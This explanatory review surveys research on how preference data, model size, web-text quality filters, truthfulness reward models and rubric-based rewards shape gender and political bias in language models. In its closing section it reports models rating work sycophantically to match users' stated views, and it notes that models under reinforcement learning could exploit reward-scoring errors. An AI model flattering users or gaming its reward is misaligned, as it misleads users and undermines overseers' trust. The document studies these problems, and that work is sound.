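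The content of the preference data can matter more than whether a model went through preference training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) compares two 32-billion-parameter models from the OLMo 3 family that went through the same training stages. One model's preference data ranked chat replies, and its preference for harmless options rose sharply during preference training. The other model's data ranked a strong model's reasoning above a weak one's, and it stayed close to its base version. A preference for harmlessness is not a political slant, but the result suggests that raters' views on conduct reach a model mainly through comparisons about conduct.

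### Model size with the data held fixed

Two studies compared social bias across model sizes while keeping the training text the same. In *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained BERT, an older type of model that fills gaps in sentences, at four sizes from 11 million to 110 million parameters. They trained one set of models on Wikipedia and another on Common Crawl, a largely unmoderated copy of the web. Within each set, every model was trained on the same tokens.

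| Measure of bias | Wikipedia, as size increased | Common Crawl, as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between "he" and "she" across 28 occupations | Rose slightly | Fell |
| Negative words about 50 social groups | Generally rose | Generally rose |
| Harmless sentences about those groups wrongly flagged as toxic, after fine-tuning | Fell | Fell |

Increasing model size raised or lowered bias depending on the training text and the measure. Differences in the text explain some of these results. Common Crawl was more negative about almost all the groups, and models trained on it produced the most negative words. Wikipedia linked "professor" with male pronouns more strongly. Increasing size did not remove the worst errors, since models of every size wrongly flagged sentences containing words such as "gay" unusually often.

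These models are tiny by current standards. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, introduced a more useful set for this purpose, with sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They repeated the last 7% of training for four of the models, changing masculine pronouns in the text to feminine ones and keeping everything else the same.

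Replacing masculine pronouns in the training text reduced stereotyping at all four model sizes on two tests. On one test, the larger models started out more biased and improved the most. On the other, the model with 6.9 billion parameters went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring the opposite. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn patterns in the text more thoroughly, which would explain why changing the text affected them more. The experiment varied both text and model size, but it provides no common scale for ranking their effects. The replacement is also drastic, and it reverses the imbalance between masculine and feminine pronouns rather than removing it.

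Bias does not always change steadily with model size, even when the training text is the same. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), the gender-bias scores of seven Pythia models moved up and down as size increased.

Comparisons of released models also give conflicting results, and they don't hold the training data fixed. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that open stereotyping almost disappeared in a model with 405 billion parameters, while indirect stereotyping increased with size and training data. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), larger models were significantly more biased on nine of 15 measures when a question compared social groups, but on only one when it presented a single group. Political lean appeared to grow with size in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) and to shrink in *Leveraging In-Context Learning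 for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025).

### Whose writing passes a quality filter

Developers often use Wikipedia as a model of good text when they filter training data, as Meta did for Llama 3. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined whose writing this kind of filter favors. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a simple classifier that learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

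Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas were more likely to count as high quality. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, after allowing for length and style. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9.

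The filter's scores also didn't match ratings of news sources' factual accuracy, so a developer who uses such a filter may exclude some groups' writing without making the remaining text more accurate.

Gururangan and colleagues measured a slant in which text the filter selected, but they did not train a language model on that text to test whether its answers were slanted too. Their schools were also not a random sample. Ceron and colleagues found that differently filtered corpora leaned the same way politically, though the strength of the lean differed on some issues, such as foreign and economic policy. Filters may therefore change whose writing a model learns from without reversing the model's political leaning.

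### Truthfulness data and political lean

Selecting for truth instead of style may not remove political bias. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three public reward models trained on human preferences. All three gave higher average scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning ones on the same topics. The larger models leaned further left, but their training data also differed.

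To remove subjective preferences, the researchers trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four data sets: Wikipedia facts, school science, common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, on each set. Eleven of the 12 resulting models leaned left, and larger models usually leaned further. Since the Pythia models share their pretraining text, this comparison isolates the effect of size much better than the first one.

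The political lean remained after the researchers removed political material from the truthfulness data. Such material made up about 2% of the misconceptions data and less than 1% of the other sets. Style may explain part of the lean, but probably not most of it. False statements may share some stylistic features with right-leaning ones, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that could only learn short word sequences reproduced the lean on the machine-written facts but not on the other three sets.

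The political test could also be classifying factual questions as political. If a left-leaning statement about climate change agrees with the scientific evidence and its right-leaning counterpart does not, a reward model that favours truth should score the first higher, but the test would still count this as a left lean.

The results by topic suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Fulay and colleagues published a regression from which one can calculate the average advantage of one side's statements in the truth-trained models.

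| Topic | Side with the higher reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | Left | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left | 0.12 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

The lean was more than three times as large for labour unions, where much of the disagreement concerns values, as for climate change. If scientific facts caused it, climate change should be near the top. The models may have learned in pretraining that certain political views tend to appear alongside accurate statements. Another possibility is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, worded one side's more convincingly. Researchers could test these explanations by separating claims of fact from claims of value and having people from both sides write the statements. The finding doesn't yet establish either that the truth favours one political side or that training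 for truth makes a model unfair.

### Limiting rewards to stated reasons

A preference label records which answer a rater chose but not why, so a reward model can learn a rater's prejudices along with legitimate reasons. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) address this with a rubric, a list of separately scored behaviours. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments.

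The reward is a weighted sum,

reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

where each s is an answer's score on one item and each w is that item's weight. The researchers estimated the weights from rankings made by a language model, which had the constitution as its guide. They could then inspect the weights and change them. To train a model, they generated several answers to each request, selected the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

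To test for gender discrimination, the researchers had a model recommend one of two occupations, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They varied the person's name and pronouns and kept the other details the same. They then corrupted the preference labels by reversing, with probability q, each label whose preferred answer went against the gender stereotype.

If half of the original preferences fit the stereotype, the share that fits after this change is 0.5 + 0.5q, or 70% when q = 0.4.

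As q increased, models trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotypical recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating men and women differently but none for which of them benefits, so its weights can't directly reward recommending nursing to women and engineering to men, even if the labels favour it. Some bias could still enter through other items associated with stereotypical answers.

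Researchers can also inspect and change the rubric's weights, which helped in the test of sycophancy. Models rated the same poem or mathematical solution after the user had said either that they liked it or that they disliked it, and the researchers measured the difference between the two ratings. In the reward fitted to the rankings from Google's Gemma 3, the weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages it. This mistake could have gone unnoticed in an ordinary reward model, but here the researchers could see it and replace the weight with a penalty. Larger penalties substantially reduced the difference in all three models they tested, including on arguments, which they had left out of training. The difference did not disappear, partly because sycophancy was scored imprecisely.

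Gaebler and colleagues also changed the weights on liberal and conservative arguments. This moved the models' answers in the intended direction, even on political topics excluded from training. Another language model scored the answers' political lean by estimating whether liberal or conservative Americans would like them more. Developers can use the method to adjust a model's lean on that scale, but the researchers stress that it can't determine whose values a model should reflect.

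Each comparison kept the model's size fixed and changed only the reward, so the experiments show that the form of feedback can affect bias without a larger model. They provide little evidence about the effect of the number of human raters, because language models supplied the rankings and the researchers added the gender bias artificially. The rubric scores both conduct and reasoning, so its success is not specifically evidence for sound reasoning in the training data. The models learned from a fixed set of candidate answers, whereas under ordinary reinforcement learning a model could find new answers that exploit scoring errors or behaviours missing from the rubric.
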